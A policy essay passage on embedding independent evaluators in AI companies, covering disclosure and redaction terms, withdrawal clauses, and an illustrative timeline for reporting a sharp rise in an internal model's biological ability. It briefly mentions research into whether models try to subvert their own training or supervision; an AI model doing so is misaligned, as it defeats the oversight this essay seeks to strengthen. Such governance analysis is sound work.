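The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak to the board directly. Companies would narrow their non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators publish findings and evidence, subject only to a "time-limited redaction process" to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations have signed the letter,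 including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Under such terms OpenAI could no longer block a whole text without giving a reason, as the published excerpts of its terms allow. The closed list is also narrower than Anthropic's open-ended one. But it still includes "intellectual property", which a company could interpret broadly. "Time-limited" is ambiguous too. It might mean that the company has to finish its cuts within, say, two weeks, or that the cuts expire. Both would be useful, and a contract could easily provide for both.

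The letter asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with employees. This would have helped readers of METR's November report on Anthropic, where much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic says in its October update that it is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

The five conditions don't cover silent withdrawal, which METR offered the companies in its spring pilot. A simple clause would address this by requiring the company and the evaluator to announce the work when it starts and allowing both to say so if either ends it early. The company would not have to give a reason. Fewer companies would probably sign up, but a refusal would at least be visible when their competitors had agreed.

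Parts of this are already in use. When METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research, it had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own training or supervision. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency".

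Such a right protects readers from false reassurance, but it doesn't give them the evidence or widen the evaluator's access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive promised in September.

The letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Both would help, but companies could still decline to invite back an evaluator that published bad news, because no contract can make a company renew it. Only a law requiring companies to have an evaluator would change that.

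### A sharp rise in biological ability

The invented company is now testing a new model that 300 of its engineers already use and that it has no plans to release. Without safeguards, the new model answers 51 of the sixty virus-culture questions (85 percent), up from 33 (55 percent) for the old one. The increase is unlikely to be luck, since the usual margin of error puts the true rise between about 15 and 45 points.

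Today, the public might learn nothing, and California might learn only what the company put in its confidential summary of the risks from internal use. If the company adopted all the proposals, the news might spread as follows (the dates are illustrative).

| When | Who | What they learn | What they don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Testing team, safety officer, chief executive | Everything | |
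| Day 3 | Embedded evaluators | Everything, including transcripts, on the company's premises | Copies to take away |
| Day 7 | Board and government biologists | Scores, method, a few questions, who uses the model | The marking key and training methods |
| Day 7 | All staff | Scores and new rules for using the model | Questions and transcripts |
| Day 30 | The public | That an internal model's score rose from 55 to 85 percent on sixty questions, and what the company has done about it | Questions, transcripts, the model's size |
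| Day 90 | The public | The completed reporting form and the evaluators' own report, with a ground for each cut | The same |
| After a fix | The public | Which weaknesses the tests exposed in the safeguards | Any technique that still works |

Nobody would ever publish the marking key or the dangerous transcripts. The evaluators get level 3 access because this is a large jump in ability, and they have about twenty working days for a first check in the thirty days before the public notice.

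In that check, the company might find that twenty of the sixty questions had leaked into the training data. Even if the model had answered all twenty from memory, it would still have got 31 of the other forty right, or 78 percent, far above the virologists' 30 percent. The public notice would then give both the 85 percent and the 78 percent. If the company had announced 85 percent on the first day, it would have had to correct itself within a month.

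A company would resist the notice on day 30 more than any other step, and with some reason. Thieves would learn from it that a model worth stealing exists, when few people outside the company know about it. The company could ask to wait until it had strengthened its security. A fair rule might allow one sixty-day extension if the evaluators approve it, and let them announce that they had done so. Without such a limit, the company could delay the notice indefinitely.

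If the company ended the evaluators' access on day 20, the withdrawal clause would be the most important part of the contract, because it would let outsiders know that the evaluators had left early. They would not know the score, but journalists and legislators would have a reason to ask why the evaluators had left. Under the terms of METR's spring pilot, outsiders would have heard nothing and had no reason to suspect that there was a result.

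The schedule also starts only when somebody runs the test. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* asked companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, but 300 engineers had this model before it was tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check of the final version, shortly before release, comes too late for dangers that arise during development. For a model with no release date, such a check might never happen. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise an alarm. An embedded evaluator could notice in the first week that engineers were using a new model that nobody had yet tested with the sixty questions.
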